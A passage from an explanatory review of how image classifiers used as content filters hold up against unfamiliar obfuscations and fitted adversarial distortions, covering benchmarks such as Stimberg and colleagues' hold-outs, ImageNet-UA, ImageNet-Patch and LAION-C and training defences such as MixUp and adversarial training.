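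A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Inception ResNet V2 averages 41.3% over the three hold-outs, but its worst-case accuracy is 8.4%, barely above the 6.25% that a model would get by giving the same answer for every image. An adversary with three attempts would succeed on more than 90% of images.

Worst-case accuracy also depends on which obfuscations are in the set and how many there are. Adding one can lower the score but never raise it. If failures are independent, adding a fourth obfuscation on which the model is 80% accurate would lower the 51.2% in the earlier example to 41.0%. A worst-case score over three obfuscations is therefore not comparable with one over ten. Stimberg and colleagues calculated the score for all 1,540 ways of choosing three obfuscations from the 22. The three they had chosen for their own score gave one of the lowest results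 for every group of models except CLIP, which does relatively well on PerspectiveComposition.

### Top-k accuracy

Top-k accuracy is a more lenient score. Its worst-case version requires the right category to be among the model's k best guesses under all three hold-outs. With k = 5, the best CLIP model's worst-case accuracy rises from 55.5% to 87.6%, the highest that Stimberg and colleagues report. CLIP also leads with k = 3, but ViT-B8 leads when only the first guess counts. So CLIP often ranks the right category near the top even when it doesn't rank it first.

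However, five guesses are much more likely to include the right answer with 16 categories than with 1,000. The AugLy test also used top-5 accuracy, but there the five guesses covered only 0.5% of the categories. Here they cover 31%, so a model could score 31% by listing the same five super-classes for every picture.

A real filter that used the top five guesses would raise many false alarms. Suppose one of the 16 categories is prohibited and the filter flags every picture that has this category among its top five. Even if the right category is always among the five, the other four are wrong. Averaged over the possible choices of prohibited category, the filter would flag 4 in 15 permitted pictures, or about 27%. If prohibited pictures were as rare as the distorted sexual images that Yuan and colleagues found, about one in 930, the filter would raise roughly 250 false alarms for every prohibited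 picture it received. Stimberg and colleagues conclude that accepting more than one guess is a workable defence only where false alarms don't matter.

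## What training on known obfuscations does for unknown ones

A platform's engineers can add examples of a new obfuscation to the filter's training data, but the people posting the pictures can then switch to a different one. The engineers therefore need to know whether the training also helps against obfuscations they haven't seen. Stimberg and colleagues trained models on more than 60 subsets of their 19 training obfuscations and tested them on the three hold-outs. The models became very good at the types they had trained on but improved on a hold-out mainly when the training set contained something like it.

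### General augmentation of clean images

Engineers can also try to prepare a model without obfuscated examples. One way is data augmentation, which randomly alters ordinary training images so that the model learns from more varied ones. Stimberg and colleagues compared seven augmentation schemes on ResNet-50 models trained only on clean ImageNet images.

MixUp blends two whole pictures and their labels in the same proportion. For pictures x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the model trains on

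x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the label y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a boat shows faintly through a photograph of a dog, and the correct answer is 70% dog and 30% boat. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label according to area. AugMix works on one picture at a time. It applies several short chains of random edits, such as rotations, and blends the results with the original. The label stays the same, and the training penalises the model for giving different answers to different versions of the picture. The other four schemes were simple colour changes, random erasing (which blanks out a rectangle), and AutoAugment and RandAugment, which pick edits from a list.

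All seven schemes raised worst-case accuracy, but only MixUp and CutMix raised accuracy on each of the three hold-outs. MixUp gave by far the largest gain overall and clearly helped on 15 of the 19 training obfuscations. AugMix, one of the strongest methods on ImageNet-C, helped a lot with LowContrastTriangles but didn't help with PerspectiveComposition, which looks very different from ImageNet-C's noise and blur.

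MixUp and CutMix did best on obfuscations that resemble their own alterations. Among the seven schemes, MixUp gave the best results on IconOverlay, ImageOverlay and TextOverlay, which all lay something over the photograph. CutMix was best on PhotoComposition and BackgroundBlurComposition, which place one picture inside another, and also on InvertLines. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) had already shown that such similarity can predict how much an augmentation helps against common corruptions, and warned that progress on any fixed set of corruptions may therefore carry over poorly to dissimilar ones.

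*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on unknown obfuscations resembling known ones. If an augmentation produces pictures throughout a small neighbourhood of the original, a model that fits them all has a low error everywhere in that neighbourhood. Yoo and Yoon prove that small changes to a picture can have the same effect on the output as small changes to the model's parameters. The error therefore also stays low when the parameters change slightly, and such "flat" solutions tend to generalise better. In their tests, augmentations that produced many pictures close to the original, such as AugMix, helped fairly consistently with several kinds of unfamiliar data. StyleAug, which repaints pictures in other styles, produced almost no pictures close to the original and was less reliable.

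Their theory gives an upper limit on the model's error on unfamiliar pictures:

error on unfamiliar pictures < error on augmented training pictures + D + C.

C shrinks as the augmentation covers a larger neighbourhood. D measures how far apart the familiar and unfamiliar collections of pictures are. It is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of pictures differs between them. For an obvious obfuscation, D is close to 1. For example, pictures covered in a coloured pattern make up almost none of ImageNet but all of ColorPatternOverlay. When D is this large, the formula allows an error of 100%, so it guarantees nothing about such obfuscations. For the same reason, AugMix's failure on PerspectiveComposition is compatible with the theory.

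### Training on one obfuscation at a time

For their training experiments, Stimberg and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-50, trained for the equivalent of 300 passes through ImageNet. Half of the training images were clean, and each obfuscation made up an equal share of the other half. Error bars, where reported, show the standard deviation across five models that differed only in their random seeds.

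They first trained a separate model on each obfuscation, together with clean pictures. The table lists the gains they describe on obfuscations that the model hadn't trained on.

| Obfuscation in training | Obfuscation in the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halftoning, LineShift, StyleTransfer, TextOverlay or Texturize | ColorPatternOverlay (hold-out) | Significant |
| PerspectiveTransform or PhotoComposition | PerspectiveComposition (hold-out) | Small |
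| Interleave | InvertLines and LineShift | Strong |
| RotateImage | SwirlWarp | Clear |
| PhotoComposition | BackgroundBlurComposition | Over 30 points |
| BackgroundBlurComposition | PhotoComposition | Under 10 points |

Most of these pairs make sense. Interleave, InvertLines and LineShift all cut the picture into stripes. ColorPatternOverlay adds a false texture, and three of the obfuscations that help with it (Halftoning, StyleTransfer and Texturize) replace the original texture, which may teach a model to rely less on texture.

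The last two rows show that transfer can be largely one-way. PhotoComposition surrounds the shrunken photograph with unrelated objects, while BackgroundBlurComposition surrounds it only with a blurred copy of itself. A model that has learned to find a small object among unrelated ones can probably also find it in front of a blur, but training only on blurred backgrounds doesn't teach a model to ignore other objects. If this explanation is right, engineers who can collect examples of only one type should choose the harder one.

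PerspectiveComposition improved surprisingly little, given that it is roughly a combination of PerspectiveTransform and PhotoComposition. Neither of the two helped much by itself.

Earlier research on simpler distortions had found even less transfer. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) trained a separate network from scratch on each type of distortion and found that this generally didn't help with the others. It also tried training on pairs of distortions and on all but one, and concluded that adding distorted pictures may not be enough. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), points out that the networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on. But even a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, rotation and four other distortions couldn't cope with uniform noise. Salt-and-pepper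 noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, so visual resemblance is an unreliable guide to what will transfer.

*AR2* (2025) is more encouraging. It presents a method for repairing a trained network's weakness to one common corruption and tests how the repair affects the others. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of tiny corrupted pictures, about 97% of the results for other corruptions stayed the same or improved, many of them substantially. Nearly all the harm came from repairs for contrast. However, the benchmark includes several kinds of noise and several kinds of blur, so most corruptions are similar to another in the set. The 97% also includes unchanged results, which don't show that a repair prepares a model for new corruptions.

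### Leaving one out and adding more

Real filters can train on many obfuscations at once. To see how much each type contributes, Stimberg and colleagues trained models on 18 of the 19 training obfuscations, leaving out a different one each time. Accuracy on ColorPatternOverlay fell significantly without LineShift. Leaving out StyleTransfer made little difference, presumably because models learn much the same thing from Halftoning and Texturize.

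Testing each of these models on the obfuscation left out of its training gives 19 more tests of generalisation. The results varied widely. Training on the other 18 types barely helped on IconOverlay, even though some of them also lay photographs or text over the image. The weak transfer is therefore not just due to the choice of three unusually hard hold-outs.

The researchers then started with one obfuscation and added the others one by one. Accuracy on a held-out obfuscation stayed mostly flat, except for jumps when certain types were added. Accuracy on the training obfuscations not yet added rose at first, but later additions such as TextOverlay brought no significant further gain. Clean accuracy rose slightly.

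The order in which the obfuscations were added explains some of the levelling off. The researchers ranked them by how much each one alone improved average accuracy on the 19 training types and added the best first, so later additions were likely to improve that average less. The ranking did not use hold-out accuracy, so the flat stretches there are harder to explain this way.

Another possible explanation is dilution, because a single obfuscation type makes up half of all training pictures when it is used alone but only 2.6% when there are 19 types. Over 300 passes through ImageNet, however, that is still about 10 million pictures of each type. The models also became highly accurate on all 19 types, so they evidently had enough training pictures of each.

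### Training on all 19

Stimberg and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes on the full set of training obfuscations. All three did well on those obfuscations, but even the largest, a ResNet-200, improved only modestly on the hold-outs. Larger Big Transfer, ConvNeXt and ViT models clearly outperformed it without training on any of the obfuscations.

The larger models in this comparison also differ in design, and most had first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, so the comparison doesn't show that size matters more than the choice of training pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives figures that help to separate these factors. At least on the common corruptions in ImageNet-C, changes to the model made more difference than extra data. Increasing a small CLIP model's training set from 400 million to 2 billion pictures only reduced its average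 failure rate from 38.4% to 37.5%. With OpenAI's original training data, the small model failed on 35.6%, while a larger one that also cut pictures into smaller patches failed on 24.8%.

Stimberg and colleagues also trained a medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-B16, with and without obfuscated images. It did well on the held-out obfuscations even without this training. Adding the 19 training obfuscations significantly improved its accuracy on ColorPatternOverlay and LowContrastTriangles but not on PerspectiveComposition, and this limits how far the worst-case score can rise. Pre-training it on ImageNet-21K made little difference.

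The transformer's advantage over the ResNets may come partly from augmentation. Its training included MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, whereas the ResNets in the obfuscation experiments had only random cropping and colour changes. MixUp was the best of the seven schemes on a ResNet-50, so a useful next test would be to train a ResNet with both MixUp and the 19 obfuscations.

After training on all 19 types, the transformer scored above 90% on every one and above 95% on most. The researchers take this as evidence that nearly all the obfuscated pictures still show their original content. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) draw a weaker conclusion from a similar experiment. Their benchmark has six artificial distortions designed to be rare even in huge collections of web pictures. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on about 336,000 pictures with these distortions. Accuracy rose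 from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, which rebuilds a picture from small tiles, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, which covers it with patches from other images, so the pictures still contain information a model can learn from. But Li and colleagues think the model probably used cues that people don't, so a high score after training can't replace a check by people.

### Methods designed for unfamiliar data

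Machine-learning researchers have developed training methods for distribution shift, the situation in which a model meets data unlike its training data. Stimberg and colleagues tried four of them with all 19 training obfuscations:

- Invariant Risk Minimization looks for features that allow the same classifier to work well under every obfuscation.
- DeepCORAL makes the statistics of the model's internal features similar across obfuscations.
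- A domain-adversarial neural network trains a second network to guess the obfuscation from the features, while the first learns features that make guessing hard.
- Just Train Twice trains a model, finds the pictures it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them.

For every method except Just Train Twice, the researchers labeled each training picture with its obfuscation. None of the four methods significantly improved on standard training, possibly because the first three train a model to treat the 19 known obfuscations alike, which doesn't ensure that it will treat a new one the same way.

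### Small-norm adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small-norm perturbations. Each step computes a perturbation that increases the model's error on a training picture, then trains the model on the perturbed version. Stimberg and colleagues capped the change to any pixel value at 4/255, half the typical limit. When they also trained on obfuscations, they perturbed both the clean and the obfuscated pictures.

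Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the held-out obfuscations, although Kireev and colleagues had reported that it can help with common corruptions. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that the results differ because obfuscations often change a picture drastically. Training on obfuscations gave no protection against small-norm perturbations, so a platform concerned about both has to defend against each separately.

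The paper concludes that small-norm adversarial training doesn't help against obfuscations, but its detailed results are more mixed. In models otherwise trained only on clean pictures, the method significantly improved accuracy on seven of the 19 training obfuscations: Halftoning, IconOverlay, Interleave, LineShift, RotateBlocks, TextOverlay and WavyColorWarp. If the researchers had chosen three of these as hold-outs, they might have recommended the method. But the gain has little practical value for a platform that already has examples of these obfuscations, because training directly on the examples works very well.

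### Other ImageNet tests

Stimberg and colleagues also tested whether training on obfuscations helps with other kinds of unusual pictures. They evaluated a ResNet-50, trained with and without the obfuscations, on eight variants of ImageNet. Two contain fairly ordinary photographs, one with corrected labels and the other newly collected. The others contain naturally difficult photographs, artworks, sketches, pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and two sets of synthetic corruptions.

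Accuracy improved on all eight, mostly by small amounts, and the largest gain was on synthetic corruptions. On ImageNet-C, the gains grew with the severity of the corruption but came mainly from noise. The researchers suggest that both noise and obfuscations force a model to work with less information. They suspect that this transfer is also one-way, so training on noise would do little to help models handle obfuscations, but they didn't test this.

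### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has produced some better training methods, but it hasn't solved the problem of unseen obfuscations. Li and colleagues still call generalisation to new distortions an open question. They ask other researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because testing a model on distortions it was trained on doesn't measure how it handles new ones.

It is often hard to tell how much a test distortion differs from those used in training. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) discusses this problem for invisible image watermarks, where researchers often claim robustness to distortions that a system didn't train on. The paper recommends recording whether each test distortion was absent from training, present at a similar strength, or present only at other strengths. Even then, a distortion recorded as absent can closely resemble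 one used in training. In *BIRD* (2025), researchers trained networks on 15 types of common corruption, used them to teach other networks, and tested those on four held-out types. One of the four was speckle noise, but the 15 already included three other kinds of noise. Good results on such a test are weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar distortions than results on PerspectiveComposition are.

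Some new methods are meant only for distortions that engineers already know. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts with two copies of the same vision transformer. One copy stays fixed and processes clean pictures, while the other learns to produce the same internal features from distorted versions. In most of the paper's ImageNet tests, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on distorted pictures. But the method trains a separate model for each distortion, so a platform would first have to identify the obfuscation.

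Studies that test models on distortions they weren't trained on mostly find little transfer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that gains from fine-tuning on corrupted images didn't extend to high-frequency perturbations, which alter fine detail. Vision-language models can show the same pattern. In *SMSP* (2026), fine-tuning on hidden letters and digits raised one model's accuracy on them from 11.6% to 22.9% but barely changed its accuracy on other hidden figures.

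Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied attacks optimized against the model. After adversarial training on one type of small-norm perturbation, a model classified 70.0% of pictures correctly under that type, but only 0.1% correctly under all 12 types tested. The researchers tried four added penalties, and the best raised the 0.1% to 6.2% by discouraging large changes in the model's output when random noise was added to a picture. In a related experiment, fine-tuning a model only on a new attack lowered its accuracy on the original one from 69.7% to 45.5%. With a penalty in both stages of training, accuracy fell only to 62.2%. A platform that updates its filter for a new obfuscation should therefore retest it on the old ones.

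*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports the most promising recent result. Its training method, VAC, is inspired by the development of human sight and improves robustness to image distortions without training on distorted images. Engineers can combine it with augmentation and other existing methods. The reported gains are for general image distortions, so VAC would still need testing on obfuscations such as PerspectiveComposition.

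## What changes when the distortion is fitted to the model

Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark tests every model on the same pictures. An adversary who can study one model may do better by adjusting a distortion until that model fails. Researchers imitate this adversary with optimised distortions. For each picture and each model, they search for values of a pattern's position or colour that increase the model's error, rather than drawing those values at random.

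Let A(x, δ) be picture x after a distortion with parameters δ. A fixed test set draws δ once and keeps it. An optimised test looks for

max L(f(A(x, δ)), y), over all δ of size at most ε,

where ε is the strength limit and L is the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label y less probability. Adversarial training puts this search inside a second problem, which gives the min-max formula

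min over θ of the average of [max over permitted δ of L(f(A(x, δ)), y)],

where θ stands for the parameters of the model f and the average runs over the training pictures. The inner part is the search for the most damaging distortion, and the outer part is the training.

The same model can score very differently against the same pattern, depending on how the test chooses the pattern's position. Suppose a striped pattern can sit in 100 positions on a photograph. Of 100 test photographs, a model recognises 40 whatever the position, fails on another 40 in 5 of the 100 positions, and fails on the last 20 in half of them. With one random position per photograph, its expected accuracy is 40 + 38 + 10, or 88%. If it must recognise each photograph in three random positions, the figure falls to about 77%, and with 20 positions to about 54%. Searching all 100 positions finds every failure and lowers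 accuracy to 40%.

Real distortions can have thousands of parameters, so nobody can try every setting. Researchers usually follow the gradient of the loss to search for settings that cause errors. The search can miss some of these settings, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

### ImageNet-UA in 2019

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests defences against optimised distortions they haven't trained on. This version uses 100 ImageNet categories and six distortions. JPEG alters the picture in its compressed form, Fog and Snow simulate weather, Gabor covers the picture with a noise texture, and Elastic warps it. The sixth is a small perturbation with a cap on its ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the pixel changes. Fitting the distortions to a model changed how they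 looked. Optimised snowflakes were fainter than random ones but better at exposing the classifier's weaknesses.

The researchers test each distortion at six strengths. The range starts where a model trained against the distortion still does about as well as an ordinary model on unaltered pictures. It ends where such a model's accuracy drops below 25% or the pictures start to confuse people. The score for one distortion is

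UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training against that distortion).

A model with a UAR of 50 is half as accurate as models trained on the distortion. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR across the six distortions.

In this version, Kang and colleagues found that defences could become too specialised. When they raised the cap in ℓ∞ adversarial training from 8 to 32 brightness steps, the score against ℓ∞ perturbations rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but mUAR fell from 42.2 to 31.8. Testing only against ℓ∞ perturbations would have missed the fall in mUAR.

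Training against ℓ2 perturbations worked better, raising mUAR from 14.0 for an ordinary model to 50.7. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so limiting it still allows a large change to a few pixels. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9.

### The enlarged version of 2023

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper in 2023 under the same title and replaced most of the benchmark. A publication record from September 2023 lists the revised work as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*. The new benchmark has 19 distortions, eight of which count towards the score, and covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its score, UA2, is the average accuracy under those eight distortions at medium strength. UA2 isn't comparable with mUAR, which divides accuracy by what direct training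 achieves.

The strength limit applies to the distortion's parameters, not to the pixels. In Snow, for example, it limits how much the search can change the flakes' brightness. A picture can therefore change visibly while staying within the limit, so these distortions resemble obfuscations more than ordinary small-norm perturbations do.

To check that the pictures were still readable, the researchers had four people label each one from a list of categories and took the majority answer. That answer was correct for 95.4% of the clean pictures and about 91% of the distorted ones. Glitch was the exception at 80.2%, so some of the models' errors on it may be on pictures that people can't read either.

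The table gives the 2023 accuracies of two strong models. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images, without adversarial training. The ConvNeXt model was adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Distortion | Visible effect | DINOv2 | ConvNeXt with ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Compression-like damage | 14.3% | 39.0% |
| Elastic | Warped outlines | 42.6% | 23.8% |
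| Wood | Rings like wood grain | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Glitch | Grey bars with shifted colours | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| Kaleidoscope | Coloured polygons on top | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| Pixel | Coarse blocks | 17.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Snowflakes | 14.2% | 30.2% |
| Gabor | Noise texture on top | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| UA2 | | 27.7% | 22.3% |

UA2 takes the worst case within each distortion but then averages over the eight. An adversary who could also choose among the eight distortions would lower accuracy further, to at most 14.2% for DINOv2 and 2.5% for the ConvNeXt model.

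DINOv2's lead may also be partly due to the search method. Against ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, its accuracy was 15.3% under the standard gradient search but 0.0% under parts of AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The same stronger search lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues also used the standard search for the eight distortions, so a stronger search might lower DINOv2's UA2 considerably.

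### Random and optimised versions of the same distortions

The 2023 paper also compares ResNet-50 models on random and optimised versions of the distortions.

| Training | Accuracy, random parameters | Accuracy, optimised parameters (UA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| MixUp | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, cap 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 43.2% | 13.9% |

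The adversarially trained models rank last when the distortion's parameters are random but first when they are optimised. They do poorly in the random test mostly because they are less accurate on unaltered photographs. The ℓ2-trained model recognises only 56.1% of these, compared with 76.1% for the standard model. Random distortions lower its accuracy by 12.9 points and the standard model's by 20.9.

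This probably helps explain why small-norm adversarial training looked unhelpful on Stimberg and colleagues' hold-outs. Their distortions use random parameters, so their test resembles the middle column. A platform that expects attackers to fit distortions to its model could reasonably choose a defence that does badly on such a test, but that defence would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

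### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the pixel norm with something closer to human judgement. They pass both pictures through a neural network and compare its internal responses:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of the network's responses to picture x, scaled so that large layers don't dominate. Perceptual adversarial training then uses the min-max formula with a limit on d. During training, the search may move, recolour or blur parts of the picture in any combination, as long as d stays small.

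Laidlaw and colleagues tested the model on ImageNet-100 against five attacks it hadn't trained on: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, changes to the JPEG representation, small spatial shifts and recolouring. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 0.5% for ℓ∞ adversarial training and 12.3% for ℓ2 adversarial training. They explain that equally noticeable attacks can have very different pixel norms but similar values of d, so a single limit on d can cover them all.

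An attack that searches within a limit on d reduced the same defended model's accuracy to 2.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after normal training.

These attacks are also much less visible than obfuscations. The researchers showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether they were the same. At the strengths used in the test, people noticed four of the attacks in only 11–17% of pairs, but noticed recolouring in 42%. A model that resists nearly invisible changes may still fail when polygons cover the picture.

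The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA tests this on more visible distortions. On 100 categories, perceptual training scored 26.2%, hardly more than the 25.0% for ℓ2 training in the paper's detailed results. Adding a penalty for variation in the model's internal features raised the score to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. The large advantage that Laidlaw and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the attacks being subtle.

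### Distortions fitted to a different model

Outsiders usually can't compute gradients on a platform's filter, but they can fit a distortion to a model they have and hope that it also works on the filter. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) turns this approach into a benchmark. The researchers optimised ten small square patches on three older networks together, each patch meant to make a model classify a picture as a particular object, such as a banana or a cup. They then put every patch on the same 5,000 photographs, which gives 50,000 test pictures that anyone can reuse without optimising new patches. RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their resistance to attacks, uses the same photographs.

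ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both classify 69.7% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only ResNet-18 was among the three networks used to make the patches. The patches lower its accuracy to 28.9% and GoogLeNet's to 46.9%. ResNet-18 classifies 43.1% of the patched pictures as the patch's intended object, compared with 9.0% for GoogLeNet. So the patches still cause many errors on a model they were not fitted to, but seldom the intended one. For someone trying to get past a filter, any error that hides the prohibited content may be enough.

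Pintor and colleagues extended the test to 127 models and compared the optimised patches with random ones. Accuracy with random patches correlated almost perfectly with clean accuracy (0.99), so testing with them adds little information beyond clean accuracy. With optimised patches the correlation fell to 0.85, mainly because adversarially trained models did better than their clean accuracy would suggest. The researchers call their benchmark a fast but approximate first check, because attacking the target model itself would be more accurate.

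Kaufmann and colleagues found the same middle ground for their eight distortions, in an experiment with 1,000 pictures:

| Model | Random parameters | Fitted to another model | Fitted to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 37.0–43.2% | 13.2% |
| ViT-small | 69.2% | 53.3–60.0% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7% | 65.3–67.7% | 12.2% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 58.2% | 50.1–50.4% | 21.4% |

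Swin is another type of vision transformer. Each range covers distortions fitted to the three other models in the table. The figures can be compared with each other but not with the UA2 scores above, since ResNet-50 scores 13.2% here and 1.6% there. On average, a distortion fitted to another model causes about an eighth to a third of the extra damage caused by one fitted to the target. The order of the models also changes, with ViT-small second when the parameters are random and last when the distortion is fitted to it.

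### What a fixed score says about an adversary who adapts

A low score on a fixed benchmark shows that a model is vulnerable to any adversary who can make the same alterations. If a model recognises 60% of pictures under one random version of an obfuscation, someone who can choose the version will succeed on at least about 40%. A high score doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand such an adversary, as ConvNeXt-V2-tiny's fall from 74.7% to 12.2% illustrates. A model that scores higher than another on a fixed set may also do worse against someone who studies both.

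How far accuracy falls depends on what the adversary can find out about the model. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes attacks with full access to a model's internals as the hardest threat and the focus of rigorous evaluation. That is a sensible standard for a defence claimed to withstand any attack, but many people who post prohibited pictures have no such access.

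Trying many random distortions may not make up for this. In another experiment from the 2023 paper, a model still had 74.1% accuracy after 1,000 random tries per picture, while a gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. The settings that fool the model must usually be very rare, because 1,000 random tries would almost certainly find one if they made up even 1% of the possibilities. The paper doesn't name the model, and the result applies to distortions of limited strength. Still, it suggests that someone who keeps re-editing a picture blindly may do little better than the random versions in a fixed benchmark, unless they make the distortion stronger or switch to another kind.

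When a filter is public, as Yahoo's 2016 detector is, anyone can compute its gradients without sending the platform any test pictures. A fixed benchmark score is therefore a poor basis for trusting such a filter, and its developers would need to test it with distortions fitted to that exact model.

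## How models compare with people on distortions neither has seen

Tests of unfamiliar distortions assume that the model has not trained on anything like them. This assumption is fairly safe for a model trained only on ImageNet, which contains mostly ordinary photographs, but not for one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them noisy, blurred or heavily compressed. Such a model may do well on ImageNet-C simply because its training data included similar corruptions.

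Li and colleagues built LAION-C to get around this problem. Its six distortions are so artificial that they should be rare even in LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web pictures on which many vision models have trained. They also tested people on the distorted pictures, so LAION-C is one of the few benchmarks that can compare models with people directly.

### How much exposure matters

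Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured how much CLIP's surprisingly good recognition of drawings, paintings and other renditions depends on seeing renditions in training (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They trained a classifier to tell renditions from photographs and used it to select 57 million photographs from LAION. They then trained one CLIP model on these photographs and another on 57 million random LAION pictures, of which roughly 8–14% were renditions. The model trained on photographs did slightly better on photographs, but it recognised 17.8% of the renditions in the test sets, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on random pictures. So more than half of the latter model's accuracy on renditions depended on having seen renditions in training.

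*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), by several of the same researchers, reported that CLIP lost little accuracy when trained without the pictures that most resembled the test pictures. That seemed to suggest the opposite, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that the reduced training set still contained at least 11 million renditions. A model can evidently benefit from seeing a style without seeing near copies of the test pictures, so searching for duplicates can't rule out exposure to that style.

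Nobody has shown that exposure explains a similar share of the progress on ImageNet-C, though the progress itself is clear. Li and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their models stayed near or above 60% even as the corruptions grew stronger. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption error of 19.6 for its largest model, down from 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2. But common corruptions can still cause errors. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that even mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if it were behind frosted glass, lowered vision-language models' scores on a set of questions about images by about 8 points. Resampling or warping the pictures lowered scores by up to 34 points.

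The doubt about exposure also applies to obfuscations that are already common online. Web pages contain many captioned pictures, collages and photographs in decorative frames, and some obfuscations in the ImageNet-based benchmark look much like these. Stimberg and colleagues found that CLIP did slightly worse than an ImageNet-trained model with the same image network on two of the hold-outs, but better on PerspectiveComposition, which fits a photograph into a scene such as a phone screen. They suggest that CLIP's web data probably contained similar pictures.

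The rule against training on the hold-outs can't prevent this kind of exposure. The exposure helps a platform as long as people keep using the same obfuscations, but it means a web-trained model's score on the hold-outs may overestimate how well the model would handle a new obfuscation.

### Six artificial distortions

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Visual cues it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
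| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small photographs of similar colour | Edges and texture |
| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways, separates the colours and adds horizontal lines | Overall layout |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws it with short, bent vertical lines | Outlines and fine detail |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars | Outlines and colour |
| Stickers | Scatters small pieces of other photographs over it | Parts of the object |
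| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | Brightness and edges |

Li and colleagues used 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 super-classes. The super-classes differ somewhat from those of Stimberg and colleagues, with fish, snakes and fruit but no airplanes. Li and colleagues excluded photographs that showed objects from more than one super-class, so that a model wouldn't lose points for naming a second object. They applied six distortions to each photograph at five strengths, which produced 131,040 test pictures. To score a model, they averaged its probabilities within each super-class, as in the ImageNet-based benchmark.

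Each distortion has five strength levels, chosen so that accuracy falls from nearly perfect at the first to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) at the fifth, for either people or a medium-sized vision transformer. Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest.

### Are the distortions really new to the models?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, which easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage. This is good evidence that models have seen ImageNet-C's corruptions, but it doesn't show that they haven't seen LAION-C's. The researchers report no matching search for mosaics or glitch effects, which people make for fun,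 and their code for LAION-C's Glitched distortion borrows from a public program for making glitch pictures.

Their second argument is that models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. But a distortion can be hard without being new. Every model will fail on a photograph blurred until nothing is recognisable, however many blurred pictures it has seen. The researchers also deliberately made the strongest versions of their distortions close to impossible.

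The third piece of evidence is a distance between collections of pictures, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network, here a CLIP model, turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. For two collections whose features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, which record how the features vary together,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

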